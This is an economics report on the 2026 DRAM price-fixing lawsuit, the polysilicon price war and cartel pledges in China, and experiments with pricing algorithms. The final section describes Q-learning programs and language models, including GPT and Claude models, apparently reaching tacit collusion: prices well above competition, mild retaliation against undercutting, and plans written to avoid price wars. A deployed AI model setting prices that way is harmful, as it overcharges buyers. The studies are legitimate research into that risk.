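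Other allegations gave the plaintiffs little or no help. *DRAM II* had already found public statements to investors insufficient. The plaintiffs described meetings at industry conferences in more detail than their predecessors had, but Wise did not rely on this because the plaintiffs had not identified what the companies told one another there. She treated the small number of sellers as neutral, since it makes both a cartel and lawful imitation easier. Caixin (2026), a Chinese business publication, reports that the court also considered the companies' earlier price-fixing. That history proves that DRAM makers once organised a cartel, but it is more than twenty years old.

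The companies had argued that rivals in such a market naturally watch each other like hawks. Wise replied that their behaviour was "more akin to hawks flying in formation", GamesRadar+ reports. The companies must answer the complaint by 7 December 2026, and the first case management conference is set for 12 January 2027.

### Scarcity or agreement

The companies' defence is convincing for some of these events and weak for others. All three lost a lot of money after the slump of 2022, with Samsung's chip division alone losing about 15 trillion won (roughly $11 billion) in 2023. A company with such losses needs no agreement to cut production or postpone a factory. Each of the three is also large enough to affect the price, so it could gain by cutting output on its own, as a large generator can in a power auction.

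Slow construction explains much of the shortage that followed. At the old pace, a plant begun at the end of 2023 would have opened between mid-2025 and the end of that year. At the present pace it will open between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028, which fits MUFG's expectation that significant new capacity will arrive in 2027 and 2028. The bank estimates that AI accounts for about 70% of memory demand in 2026. But it also lists "supply discipline" by an experienced oligopoly among the causes of the shortage, meaning that the companies choose not to build too much. The term could describe companies making that choice separately or together.

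The first section's example shows why the price cannot reveal whether the producers are colluding. Three sellers who compete on quantity each make 22.5 units, and the price is 32.5. If each has just enough plant capacity for that amount, and AI raises demand so that the price becomes 190 − Q instead of 100 − Q, where Q is total output, the price jumps to 122.5 because nobody can make more until new plants open. A cartel would charge the same, because it would also run its plants at full capacity.

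Three independent sellers would build more capacity than a cartel. If the cost of the plant is ignored, independent sellers would each expand to 45 units, and the price would fall to 55. A cartel would expand to only 30 units per company and keep the price at 100. Until the new plants open, buyers would pay 122.5 in either case. An eightfold price could therefore occur with or without a cartel, and the companies' investment plans should be far more informative about whether one exists.

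Several kinds of evidence could separate the possibilities, and the plaintiffs can now seek some of it from the companies:

- **Idle machines.** If the existing lines have been full since 2024, the makers could not have produced more wafers in that period. Lines that stood idle while prices soared would be hard to explain as scarcity.
- **Small makers.** Nanya and other small producers have too little effect on the price to gain by holding back. If they could not expand either, shortages of equipment and power are the likely cause. If they expanded quickly while the three large companies did not, the large companies were probably choosing to hold back.
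- **Investment papers.** A company's internal forecasts would show whether it expected a new plant to pay, and why it delayed. Plans that assumed the other two would also refrain from building, without any public basis for the assumption, would be particularly damaging.
- **The customer questions.** Drafts and emails should show who wrote them and how they reached the other companies.

Idle lines and expanding small makers would show that the large companies were holding back supply, but not that they had agreed to do so. Tacit collusion, which American law does not punish, would produce the same pattern. To reach a jury, the plaintiffs will need evidence that tends to exclude independent action. In the first cartel, prosecutors had confessions from companies. Nobody has come forward so far in this case, but Wise's ruling allows the plaintiffs to look for evidence.

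### Chinese makers

A new seller would lower the price in either case, but it would hurt a cartel far more. In the high-demand example, a fourth independent seller as large as the others would lower the price from 55 to 46. If the three were instead a cartel selling 90 units in total at a price of 100, and they kept their output the same, an outsider could profitably build plant for 45 units, and the price would fall to 55. The cartel would then have to bring the newcomer in, fight it or give up.

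China's ChangXin is the most likely company to play that part. Caixin reported in September 2026 that its fifth-generation manufacturing process had entered mass production, with denser chips, lower power use and better cost control. Ordinary DRAM follows common standards, so buyers can switch to ChangXin fairly easily once its chips meet them.

ChangXin is still small. By the plaintiffs' figures, all makers outside the three large companies together had less than 9% of global DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2025. A newcomer with capacity for 5 units would lower the price during the shortage only from 122.5 to 117.5. A Chinese plant also takes years to build, so a high price now mostly affects how much ChangXin sells at the end of the decade.

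Governments have also kept newcomers out. The US Department of Commerce barred the company that owned the $5.7 billion factory in Fujian Province from buying American technology, saying the company probably already used some, reportedly Micron's. In October 2022, the month in which the plaintiffs say the conspiracy began, the United States also restricted sales to China of equipment for making advanced DRAM. These rules had other purposes, but they made it safer for existing makers to leave capacity unbuilt, whether or not they had agreed to.

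If Chinese makers reach a large scale, state support may lead them to build more capacity than demand justifies, which would turn the shortage into another slump. Buyers would gain during the slump unless officials propped up prices, as China has tried to do with price floors for solar-grade silicon. The slump could also drive out one of the three remaining large companies, as earlier ones drove out Qimonda and Elpida. Most forecasters expect demand to exceed supply through much of 2027, according to TechSpot. Micron has signed contracts with many customers that keep prices near their 2026 level until at least 2031, according to GamesRadar+, so those customers will still be paying shortage prices long after new plants have ended the shortage.

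## Solar-grade silicon in China: a price war and the attempt to end it

Chinese companies have already built too much capacity for making solar-grade silicon, and similar overbuilding in memory chips could one day end the shortage there. The price of solar-grade silicon fell by about 90% between 2022 and the summer of 2026, when few producers were covering their costs. Since 2025 the producers have tried to raise the price together, with encouragement from some parts of the Chinese government and a warning from another.

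Solar-grade silicon, or polysilicon, is silicon refined to very high purity. Manufacturers melt it, grow it into ingots and slice the ingots into wafers for solar cells. Most plants use the Siemens process, in which a gas containing silicon flows over hot rods and deposits silicon on them over several days. A newer method grows small granules and needs less electricity. In both, the material moves through pipes and sealed reactors, and workers mostly monitor and repair the equipment. Most of the cost is electricity, raw silicon and the plant.

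### Why half-empty plants keep running

Stopping such a plant is expensive. The industry consultant 舒书 explains in *光伏八巨头签署“不低于成本价”倡议* (2026) that frequent stops and restarts wear out the equipment and lead to costly repairs. Many owners also still owe money on their plants and would have to write off a plant's value if they closed it. They would rather keep the plant running at a low rate.

Suppose a plant can make 100,000 tonnes a year. Electricity, raw silicon and other running costs come to 25 yuan a kilogram, and fixed costs are 900 million yuan a year. At full capacity, a kilogram costs 34 yuan in total. At 35% of capacity, the fixed costs are spread over fewer kilograms, and each costs about 51 yuan. If the market price is 31 yuan (about $4.50), the plant loses 690 million yuan a year running at 35% and 900 million standing idle, so it keeps running.

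According to Bernreuter Research's *Polysilicon Price Trend* (2025), the market price forms much as in a power auction, settling between the running cost of the most expensive plant needed to meet demand and that of the cheapest plant not needed. If capacity is twice demand, the cheaper half of capacity is enough to meet demand, and only plants with running costs well below those of the most expensive plant in that half can cover their fixed costs.

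### From shortage to glut

Polysilicon was scarce in 2021 and 2022, when solar demand grew faster than producers could add capacity. 舒书 puts the peak price at nearly 3 million yuan a tonne, or 3,000 yuan a kilogram, but this is almost certainly ten times too high. pv magazine's *Polysilicon prices preserve downward trend weighed down by supply factors* (2023) gives 158.83 yuan a kilogram in May 2023, after eleven straight weeks of decline. A peak of about 300 yuan fits that figure, while 3,000 yuan would have been close to the record of $475 that Bernreuter Research gives for 2008. The fall to about 31 yuan in July 2026 was therefore about 90%, not the 99% 舒书 calculates.

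The high price led companies to add capacity. Qinghai Lihao, a newcomer, started production in August 2022 and was soon among the world's ten largest makers. But Bernreuter Research's *Top Ten Polysilicon Makers Nearly All Chinese* attributes two thirds of the capacity added between 2020 and 2024 to four established companies, Tongwei, GCL, Daqo and Xinte, which also held two thirds of the unsold stock at the end of 2024. In an earlier boom, expanding took 18 to 24 months, long enough for many companies to respond to the same shortage before any of them saw the others' output.

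Local governments added to this by competing for factories with tax breaks and cheap land. An economist quoted in 证券时报's *从行业倡议到立法破局 反内卷进入制度化治理新阶段*, a newspaper survey of Chinese competition policy, says these subsidies make disorderly price cuts possible across industries. It is unclear how much polysilicon capacity they paid for, since a price of 300 yuan was a strong reason to build without them.

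By the summer of 2026 the industry had roughly twice the usable capacity it needed, by the figures that 舒书 collected from trade associations:

| China's polysilicon industry, 2026 | |
|---|---|
| Nominal capacity | 3.4–3.6 million tonnes a year |
| Usable capacity | 2.3–2.5 million tonnes a year |
| Expected use by wafer makers | 1.16–1.27 million tonnes |
| Unsold stock | 500,000–520,000 tonnes |
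| Average operating rate | 33–38% |
| Price in July | about 31 yuan a kilogram |

The stock alone would have supplied wafer makers for about five months. Demand was also weak. New solar installations in China in the first half of 2026 were about 66% lower than in the same period of 2025, when there was an exceptional rush to build.

Chinese officials call this kind of competition "involution", meaning rivalry that exhausts every competitor and leaves none better off. The Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, first called for action against it in July 2024. The solar industry became one of the campaign's main targets.

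### The plan to buy and close plants

In the summer of 2025 the large producers began to coordinate their output under the name of "industry self-discipline". They signed commitment letters, and the China Photovoltaic Industry Association held monthly coordination meetings. The price rose from 33.98 yuan a kilogram on 1 July to 52.20 in mid-October, according to pv magazine's *China’s polysilicon prices stabilize amid consolidation push* (2025).

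Production did not fall enough to explain why the price rose by half. Bernreuter Research reports that output in November 2025 still exceeded demand and that stocks were growing. This suggests that buyers and sellers expected the producers to restrict supply. By early December the smaller suppliers were accepting slightly lower prices while the leaders held theirs, much as secret discounts had eroded the railways' official rate.

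The producers also planned to remove capacity permanently. In December 2025 they registered a jointly owned company, Beijing Guanghe Qiancheng Technology, to consolidate the industry. OPIS's *China Launches Platform for Polysilicon Consolidation; Industry Awaits Supply-Side Impact* describes the project as guided by the relevant authorities. pv magazine's *China’s competition regulator halts $7 billion plan to consolidate polysilicon industry* (2026) reports that Tongwei, GCL, Daqo, Xinte, East Hope and Asia Silicon planned to raise about 50 billion yuan to buy and idle roughly a third of the country's production. The six companies owned nearly 2.5 million of about 3.2 million tonnes of capacity.

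If the plan had raised the price by 10 yuan a kilogram on sales of 1.2 million tonnes, the industry would have earned an extra 12 billion yuan a year and recovered the plan's cost in a little over four years. But the higher price would also have encouraged newcomers to build plants, and if they could still do so in 18 to 24 months, those plants would have opened well before the cost was recovered. Producers that had contributed nothing would have gained as much on each kilogram as those that had paid.

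China's State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), which enforces both competition law and the law on prices, stopped the plan. On 6 January 2026 it called the association and the large producers to a closed meeting in Beijing and told them their joint measures risked creating a monopoly. It forbade them to agree on prices, production, sales, capacity, quotas, profit sharing or the division of the market, or to exchange price and production information. The companies had to submit corrective plans by 20 January. The association suspended its meetings, and polysilicon futures, which are contracts for later delivery, fell 9% on 8 January and another 8% the next day.

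The spot price then collapsed. pv magazine India's *China polysilicon prices fall* (2026) reports that the association estimated the industry's average total cost in January at about 54 yuan a kilogram, while some companies were selling at 43 to 45. *Chinese PV Industry Brief* (2026) gives the trade association's price for 24 June as 31 yuan. The regulator's order probably contributed, because it removed the expectation that producers would restrict supply, but the slump in installations and the stocks left from 2025 would have pushed the price down anyway. Tongwei, the largest producer, lost 5.1 billion yuan in the first half of the year.

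### The pledge of August 2026

Other parts of the government still wanted capacity to shrink. In April the industry ministry, the state planning commission and SAMR jointly called for capacity control, stricter standards, price enforcement and mergers in the solar industry. On 27 July the photovoltaic association issued a standard method for calculating costs, and on 31 July SAMR told solar companies to improve their cost accounting and check their own prices.

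On 6 August eight producers signed a pledge in Shanghai. They were the six behind the closure plan plus Qinghai Lihao and Xinjiang Goens, and they owned more than 90% of China's usable capacity (Zhang, 2026, *Eight major polysilicon producers in China pledge to avoid below-cost sales*). They promised not to sell any solar product, or offer one in any tender, below its full cost as calculated by the association's method.

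Full cost includes depreciation and administration as well as running costs. Each factory calculates its full cost from its own operating data, then compares it with the price of each product and order. A company that finds it has sold below cost must stop at once and correct the price. The signatories also agreed to monitor one another and report illegal sales to the association and SAMR. They accepted inspections by regulators and promised to close old plants that use too much energy.

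One of the companies told the journalist 蔡 (2026), in *八大硅料龙头倡议所有产品售价不得低于成本*, that the rule was not a "price alliance", because there was no uniform price and each factory's costs set its own minimum. In the example above, the plant running at 35% would have to charge at least 51 yuan, while an identical plant running at full capacity could charge 34. The first plant could not cut its price to win the orders that would reduce its costs. If everyone obeyed the rule, buyers would go to the cheapest and busiest factories, and the others would run even less until they closed. 舒书 also expects this result, and rejects the common claim that output cuts and rising costs would reinforce each other without end.

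Several participants doubted that everyone would obey. An executive at one signatory told 蔡 that some companies had ignored the minutes of earlier meetings because nobody could punish them. He also warned that "cost" could mean cash cost, production cost or full cost, so companies could exploit the ambiguity. He thought the pledge would work only if the regulator investigated and penalised those who broke it. American railway managers had reached the same conclusion about their pools by 1879. Daqo's investor office confirmed that the company had joined but did not yet know how the rule would work in practice.

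舒书 points to several weaknesses. The pledge carried no company seals, and by 7 August none of the listed signatories had announced it to their stock exchanges, as a binding contract would require. Small producers outside the group could undercut it. The signatories had different interests, since Tongwei and GCL use much of their own silicon to make wafers and panels, while Daqo and Xinte depend on selling it to others. The pledge provided for monitoring but not for punishment. The meeting reportedly also discussed refusing to supply companies that sold too cheaply and asking banks to stop lending to them. Neither idea appeared in the pledge, and 舒书 notes that Chinese law clearly forbids a joint boycott.

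Like New York's minimum price for milk, the pledge limited prices but not output. China produced about 119,000 tonnes of polysilicon in August and 120,400 in September, while wafer makers were using roughly 100,000 a month. Stocks therefore probably grew in the two months after the signing, even as the price recovered.

### Old plants and a merger

The government could also reduce capacity by regulating energy use. On 2 July it issued mandatory limits on the energy a plant may use per kilogram of polysilicon, effective from 1 January 2027. Owners must upgrade or close any plant above the limit, so producers do not have to agree on who should leave.

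The limits may remove little production. A futures analyst quoted in 金融界's *尾盘，多晶硅直线大跳水！原因是？* (2026) said in June that most plants still running were modern, and that closing the few remaining old ones would hardly affect supply. The capacity figures support this. About 1.1 million tonnes of the industry's nominal capacity were already unusable or uncompetitive, and closing all of it would leave 2.3 to 2.5 million tonnes, twice the demand. LONGi, a large maker of wafers and panels, is more hopeful that the new standards will close substandard plants throughout the solar industry.

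Mergers can reduce capacity without an agreement between competitors, because a single owner may close its own plants. In February 2026 Tongwei announced it would buy Qinghai Lihao. The analyst Bernreuter, in *Tongwei’s acquisition of Lihao promotes a polysilicon oligopoly*, called the purchase a possible "Plan B" after the regulator stopped the closure fund. He estimated it would raise Tongwei's market share to 36% and push the industry towards an oligopoly.

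SAMR approved the merger without conditions in September. It acknowledged that the combined share was high but found that ample capacity and many competitors would still constrain the company, according to 金融界's *市场监管总局无条件批准通威收购丽豪清能股权案* (2026). The two companies can make about 1.1 million tonnes a year. Other producers' usable plants can make 1.2 to 1.4 million, about as much as wafer makers need, and there is also half a year's stock. Tongwei is therefore not indispensable, but it could become so if many of the other plants closed.

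### A common floor price

On 11 October the eight producers met again, behind closed doors in Hangzhou. 证券时报's *头部硅料企业商讨划定价格底线* reports that they worked on a plan under which each company would limit its output in line with total demand. They also set a minimum price of 43 yuan a kilogram, including tax, for all polysilicon, and encouraged one another to report anyone who sold for less. They proposed minimum prices for solar panels and asked the authorities to act against state-owned companies that always bought from the lowest bidder.

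These talks went much further than the August pledge. A single minimum price for every factory takes away the low-cost producers' advantage, and companies that adjust output to total demand are restricting supply together. In January, SAMR had forbidden agreements on prices and agreements on output. The minimum was above the market price for some products. Before the national holiday at the start of October, rods sold for 43 yuan but granules for only 40.3. Standard panels for large solar farms sold for 0.65 to 0.73 yuan per watt, against a proposed minimum of 0.79. Most panel makers had not taken part in the meeting.

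Output fell afterwards, from about 109,500 tonnes in October to about 88,100 in November, and the trade association expected about 85,000 in December, with ten companies still producing, according to 东方财富网's *硅业分会：综合预计12月国内多晶硅产量将减至8.5万吨左右* (2026). At that rate, wafer makers would use 12,000 to 21,000 tonnes a month more than the industry made, but using up 500,000 tonnes of stock would still take two to three and a half years.

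The price did not hold. The price-reporting agency OPIS put it at 32.29 yuan in early July, before the pledge (*China polysilicon prices fall as output rebounds, oversupply persists* (2026)). The trade association's figure reached 43 yuan on 23 September, when producers were refusing to sell below full cost and buyers expected the October cuts (第一财经's *硅业分会：减产预期明确，本周多晶硅市场成交好转* (2026)). OPIS assessed the price at 38.79 yuan in late October, during a standoff between buyers and sellers (*China polysilicon prices hold amid market standoff, spot-futures gap* (2026)), and at 40.10 yuan in late November, when trading was thin (*China polysilicon spot trading thins amid steep futures discounts* (2026)). On 4 December the Shanghai Metals Market index stood at 36.26 yuan. More and more producers were selling cheaply, only a few were still trying to support the market, and some traders expected the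 price to fall to little more than 30 yuan (东方财富网's *多晶硅悲观探底 低价出货厂家不断涌现* (2026)).

These publishers survey different sellers, so the small differences between their figures mean little. The price clearly rose by a quarter or more after the pledge and then lost much of that gain. The pledge was probably not the only cause of the rise. Tongwei's finance chief credited both the campaign against involution and better demand, and Chinese solar installations grew in the third quarter. The later fall is easier to explain, since each producer had idle plant and unsold stock, and the price was well above its running cost.

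### Cartel or price law

These events can be read as the work of a producers' cartel that the state tolerates. The same companies have discussed prices and output since 2025, the association that ran their meetings also supplied the formula for their minimum prices, and in October they named a common price. Several ministries want less capacity and higher prices. Chinese competition law covers concerted conduct as well as written contracts, so the absence of company seals would not protect them. But in August 舒书 thought a formal investigation was unlikely and expected the regulator to steer the companies quietly towards a looser, voluntary arrangement.

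Alternatively, the government may be enforcing a law against predatory pricing. SAMR's conduct would then be consistent. In January it told the companies not to fix prices together, and in July it told each of them not to sell below its own cost. Caixin Global's *China Moves to Rein In Solar Price War as Oversupply Batters Industry* (2026) describes the energy limits and accounting rules as a technical basis for policing below-cost sales. Approving one merger while blocking a joint fund also fits this reading, since merger review is the legal route for combining competitors.

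This second reading is weak in how it defines cost. A predator accepts losses to drive out its rivals and charges more once they have gone. A company with a half-empty plant that sells a kilogram for 31 yuan, when making one more costs it 25, is only reducing its losses. A rule based on full cost forbids this ordinary response to overcapacity, and strict enforcement would raise prices for reasons that have little to do with predation. A ban on sales below running cost would catch a predator and still let the price fall as far as it does in a competitive market.

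If it is a cartel, the main winners are the producers with the highest costs, their banks and the local governments that host them. Small producers outside the group also gain, because they can sell just below the agreed price. Wafer and panel makers lose, and many of them are already unprofitable. Panel buyers lose too. The rise from 32.29 to 40.10 yuan would cost wafer makers about 9 billion yuan over a year, but it adds only about 0.016 yuan per watt to the cost of panels, a little over 2% of the price. The proposed minimum panel price would matter far more to solar farms, because it was 8 to 22% above what they were paying. Close to half of demand comes from abroad, so foreign buyers would pay part of any increase. One executive complained to 蔡 that Chinese companies were in effect subsidising foreign users. Higher Chinese prices would also help foreign producers to compete.

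If each factory's own cost were really enforced as its minimum price, the efficient producers would gain most. They could still legally undercut the others and take their customers, while the owners and lenders of high-cost plants would bear the losses. Buyers would pay more than in the price war but less than under a common minimum price. In the longer run they would have fewer sellers to choose from, and Tongwei would be by far the largest.

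The regulator's treatment of a factory with a full cost of 36 yuan would show which reading is right. Such a factory may sell at 36 under the August pledge but not under the October minimum of 43. The regulator would be enforcing a rule about costs if it left the factory alone, and the producers' price if it punished the factory for charging less than 43.

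## Experiments with algorithms that set prices

Outsiders can rarely say what memory chips or polysilicon would have cost under competition, because they do not know the producers' costs or plans. In a simulated market, researchers set the costs and demand, so they can calculate the competitive price exactly and measure how far above it the sellers' prices end up. In the experiments below, software makes all the sellers' decisions, and the sellers cannot send one another messages, so any collusion is tacit.

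### Q-learning

In 2020 the economists Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues published *Artificial intelligence, algorithmic pricing, and collusion*, and most later experiments reuse the market it describes. The sellers in that market used Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error without prior knowledge of its surroundings.

Each seller keeps a table of numbers. A row stands for a situation, here the two prices that the sellers charged in the last round, and a column stands for a price the seller could charge next. The number where they meet, called Q, estimates all the profit, present and future, that will follow from charging that price in that situation. After each round the program corrects the number it has just relied on:

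Q(s, p) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, p) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, p′)]

Here s is the old situation, p the price, π the profit it brought and s′ the new situation. The last term is the highest number in the new row, multiplied by the discount factor δ. The learning rate α sets how far one round moves the estimate. Suppose α = 0.15, δ = 0.95, an entry stands at 600, the price earns 34 and the best entry in the new row is 620. This round gives a value of 34 + 0.95 × 620 = 623, so the entry moves from 600 to about 603.

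The program usually charges the price with the highest entry in its row. Otherwise it picks a price at random, which it does often at first and then less and less. With 15 possible prices, the table has 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries, and the program has to visit each of them many times.

The two products in the market are similar but not identical, so a seller who charges a little more loses some buyers and keeps others. Each unit costs $1 to make. Seller 1's share of potential buyers is

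A / (A + B + 1), where A = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) and B = e^((2 − p₂)/0.25).

The 1 represents people who buy neither product. At the competitive price of $1.47, each seller serves 47 of every 100 potential buyers and earns about $22. Joint profit peaks at $1.92, where each serves 37 and earns about $34, and 27 people buy nothing. If one seller drops from $1.92 to $1.66 while the other keeps its price, the first earns about $41 and the other earns $20. By the first section's reasoning, the threat of a permanent return to $1.47 would prevent this if the discount factor is at least 0.39. These sellers' discount factor is 0.95, so collusion is possible in theory, but that doesn't establish whether the programs will reach it.

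Calvano and colleagues scored each outcome by profit:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A score of 0 means competition and 1 means the sellers earn as much as a single owner would. A profit of $28 each scores 0.5.

The programs settled well above the competitive price. The researchers then took over one seller for a round and made it undercut the other. The other program cut its own price in reply, though nobody had programmed the sellers to punish anything. The punishment faded over the next several rounds, and both went back to the high price. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, calls this pattern the signature of tacit collusion.

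### Objections to the Q-learning result

Calvano and colleagues counted learning as complete only when every seller's preferred price in every situation had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds in a row. That final stretch alone would last 274 years for a shop that changes prices daily, or 69 days for one that changes them every minute. While learning, the program charges random prices and loses money. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, add that competitors could easily exploit such a program.

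The two sellers also ran the same program with the same settings. Real competitors buy different software, and later work found that the result depends on how the program experiments and whether its opponent learns in the same way.

The most serious objection is that the sellers may not have colluded at all. Abada and Lambin, among others, showed that prices can also be high because programs stop trying new ones too early. Such a program may never discover that a lower price would earn more, and two of them can keep prices high by mistake. Buyers are just as badly off, but high prices caused by a mistake should disappear as soon as one seller installs better software. The way Calvano's programs responded to a forced price cut suggests that their high prices were not just a mistake.

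Other learning programs mostly do compete. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven common programs, not including Q-learning, in every combination for ten million rounds in Bertrand's market of identical goods. In 20 of the 21 pairings without a program called UCB, prices ended close to cost. Programs that could work out what each alternative price would have earned settled within 10,000 rounds, while those that learned only from their own profits typically needed about 600,000.

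UCB was the exception, as two copies of it stayed near the monopoly price. It keeps an average of what each price has earned and tends to choose the prices it has tried least. A program that stores only averages cannot identify a rival's price cut and punish it, so threats of punishment probably do not explain the high prices.

In theory, prices can also be high without threats. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026) cites a proof of this by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues for markets where one seller leads and the other follows. The first section's price-setting example, with a running cost of 10 and a cartel price of 55, shows how this can happen. Suppose seller A picks at random between 55 and 23 each round, with equal odds, whatever seller B does. If B always charges just under 23, it sells in every round and earns about 1,000. If B always charges just under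 55, it sells in only half the rounds but earns about 2,025 in each of those, or 1,012 a round on average. B therefore learns to charge just under 55. A sells only when it charges 23, and earns about 500 a round on average. Buyers pay about 55 half the time and 23 otherwise, although two Bertrand sellers would have charged 10. A regulator who looked for retaliation would find none, because A never reacts to B.

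### Language models as sellers

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to answer or continue the text it is given. It needs no training in a particular market, which removes the objection about training time. Fish and colleagues put one in charge of each seller in Calvano's market. They released the paper in 2024 and have since extended it, most recently in August 2026.

Most of the runs used GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and lasted 300 rounds. In every round, each seller's model received a text with its instructions, its cost per unit, a price ceiling, and the last 100 rounds of both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits. The model keeps no memory between requests, so it also wrote down plans and insights, which the program included in the next round's text. The text did not include the demand formula, any suggestion to retaliate, or the fact that the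 competitor was also software.

Two versions of the instructions made long-run profit the top priority and told the model to explore different strategies. Prompt 1 added that it should not do anything to "undermine profitability". Prompt 2 encouraged risky experiments and reminded the model that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Fish and colleagues ran each version 21 times, giving both sellers the same prompt.

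Both prompts produced prices above $1.47. With prompt 2, the sellers averaged $1.69 over the last 50 rounds and earned about $28.60 each, a score of 0.55. With prompt 1, they charged far more, sometimes over $1.92, and earned close to the monopoly profit. The reminder in prompt 2 added no new information, since models given prompt 1 answered correctly when asked whether a lower price sells more.

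The result held when demand varied at random and when one product was better than the other. An instruction to prefer early profits to late ones, which should make collusion harder, left the average price at $1.69. In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the test of prompt 1 with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. The average price was $1.79 and the average profit $27.19, a score of 0.43.

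When one seller had prompt 1 and the other prompt 2, both still charged more than the competitive price, but the seller with prompt 2 charged less and earned more. A firm that cares only about beating its competitor would not choose the wording that keeps prices highest.

### Plans to avoid price wars

The models' written plans give some idea of why they did not undercut each other. Of 88,419 sentences, only 239 mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. About 60% of these came from sellers with prompt 1, and those sellers also charged more.

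Fish and colleagues tested whether such sentences affect the price. They rewound each run to an early round, replaced the model's notes with advice to avoid a price war, and let it choose a price again. Over 3,024 trials the price rose by about 4 cents on average. Advice to undercut lowered it by about 4 cents. This is better evidence than the sentences alone, because a model's stated reasons may be unrelated to its choices. The effect is small compared with the 45-cent gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, though it comes from changing a single round's notes. The researchers also erased the model's insights each time, which may account for part of the effect.

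The sellers reacted to each other only weakly. With prompt 1, a price cut of 10 cents by one seller was followed by a cut of about 1 cent by the other in the next round, and about half of any change carried over from one round to the next. With prompt 2, the response was a fifth as large. Fish and colleagues read this as a pattern of reward and punishment, but it is hard to see how such mild punishment could hold a price up. If one seller cut its price from $1.92 to $1.66 and kept it there, a competitor responding at the average rate for prompt 1 would come down only to about $1.87. The first seller would keep earning about $39 a round instead of $34. A sudden large cut might bring a harsher response than these averages suggest. Ellison had the same difficulty in his study of the railway cartel.

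The models seem to keep prices high because they predict that cutting them would start a price war, though their competitor might not retaliate. Researchers do not know where this prediction comes from, because they cannot yet trace a model's behaviour to particular documents in its training data. Fish and colleagues note that later models may learn to collude from published research on collusion, including their own.

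### Two sellers who differ

Real sellers differ in patience, data and software. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* varied these one at a time in Calvano's market, with ten runs of each combination and up to 1,000 rounds a run. Most of its sellers used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download. The prompt gave patient sellers a discount factor of 0.95, and gave a factor of 0 to sellers told to consider only the current round.

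| Two sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | $1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one caring only about the current round | $1.62 | 10% |
| Both patient, but one cannot see the other's prices | $1.58 | 7% |
| Both caring only about the current round | $1.47 | 0% |
| Both patient, one using a smaller version of the model | $1.78 | 21% |
| Language model and a trained Q-learning program | $1.51 | 2% |
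| Language model and a Q-learning program still learning | $1.58 | 8% |

The sellers gain more profit than one would expect from their prices alone. By Calvano's formula, two sellers who both charge $1.80 earn about 90% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring. They earn about half of it at $1.62 and more than a third at $1.58.

In a typical run with unequal data, the seller that could not see its competitor's prices kept its own at $1.60. The other tried raising its price, got no response, and settled at $1.55 to take some of its competitor's buyers. When a language model was paired with a Q-learning program, the program kept jumping between prices and the language model eventually lowered its price too. These pairs never settled within 1,000 rounds, so their figures show only the lower price at the end. The difference in model size had little effect because the larger model tended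 to set a price and the smaller one learned to follow it.

A second set of runs with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini is less reassuring. Two patient sellers charged $2.31, well above the monopoly price, which maximises their joint profit. Compared with competition, each seller would earn hardly any more at $2.31, about $24, while buyers would pay 57% more. Pairing a patient seller with an impatient one lowered the price to $2.00, and unequal data lowered it to $2.09. The paper describes this as weaker collusion, which is fair as a description of the price, but the sellers were better off because both prices are closer to the monopoly price.

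### More sellers

With three patient sellers the DeepSeek model charged $2.00, with four $1.63 and with five $1.51. The paper gives these as 36%, 11% and 3% above the competitive price and concludes that five sellers are enough to prevent collusion. But it measures all three prices against $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, calculate $1.37 for three sellers, Lee gives $1.33 for four, and the same formula gives about $1.31 for five. The prices were 46%, 23% and 15% above those figures, and three sellers charged exactly the monopoly price. Going from three sellers to five cut the price by a quarter but did not bring it down to the competitive level.

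Lee and Park ran nine models, every seller in a market using the same one. All three of the large commercial models scored above 0 with two sellers, and lower with three:

| Model | Two sellers | Three sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 |

Five of the six smaller, freely available models earned less than competitive profits with two sellers, and the sixth, Mistral 7B, scored 0.18. The results varied a lot between runs, and each model had only six runs with three sellers.

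### Markets that mix models

Competitors who buy pricing software from one supplier may all have the same model, and sellers using a ready-made chatbot may also give it the same instructions. If collusion depended on these similarities, it would fade as sellers chose different suppliers. Lee tested this with four sellers and the cheapest models from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek. Each combination had 20 runs of 200 rounds. The competitive price was $1.33 and the monopoly price $2.05.

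| Four sellers | Average price | Profit score |
|---|---|---|
| All Claude | $1.91 | 0.79 |
| All Gemini | $2.29 | 0.72 |
| All DeepSeek | $1.51 | 0.24 |
| All GPT | $2.62 | −0.15 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | $2.08 | 0.92 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | $1.82 | 0.73 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | $1.56 | 0.33 |
| One of each | $1.41 | 0.02 |

Which model the sellers used mattered more than whether they all used the same one. Markets with a single model averaged 0.40 and mixed markets 0.31, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Adding Gemini to a market tended to raise prices, and adding Claude tended to lower them. The market with one of each model was the only mixture clearly below the average of its four models, and that result weakens after adjusting for the seven mixtures that Lee compared.

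Gemini opened at exactly $3.00 in every run and Claude at $2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds and mostly stopped moving, except in markets with GPT, where they kept drifting until the end. By then a seller could gain a lot by undercutting the others. If three sellers hold $2.05 and the fourth charges $1.50, the fourth seller's profit rises by 70% and each of the others loses more than half of its profit. Rivals were also unlikely to punish this. After round 30, Gemini and Claude cut their prices in reply to a new undercut only about one time in five.

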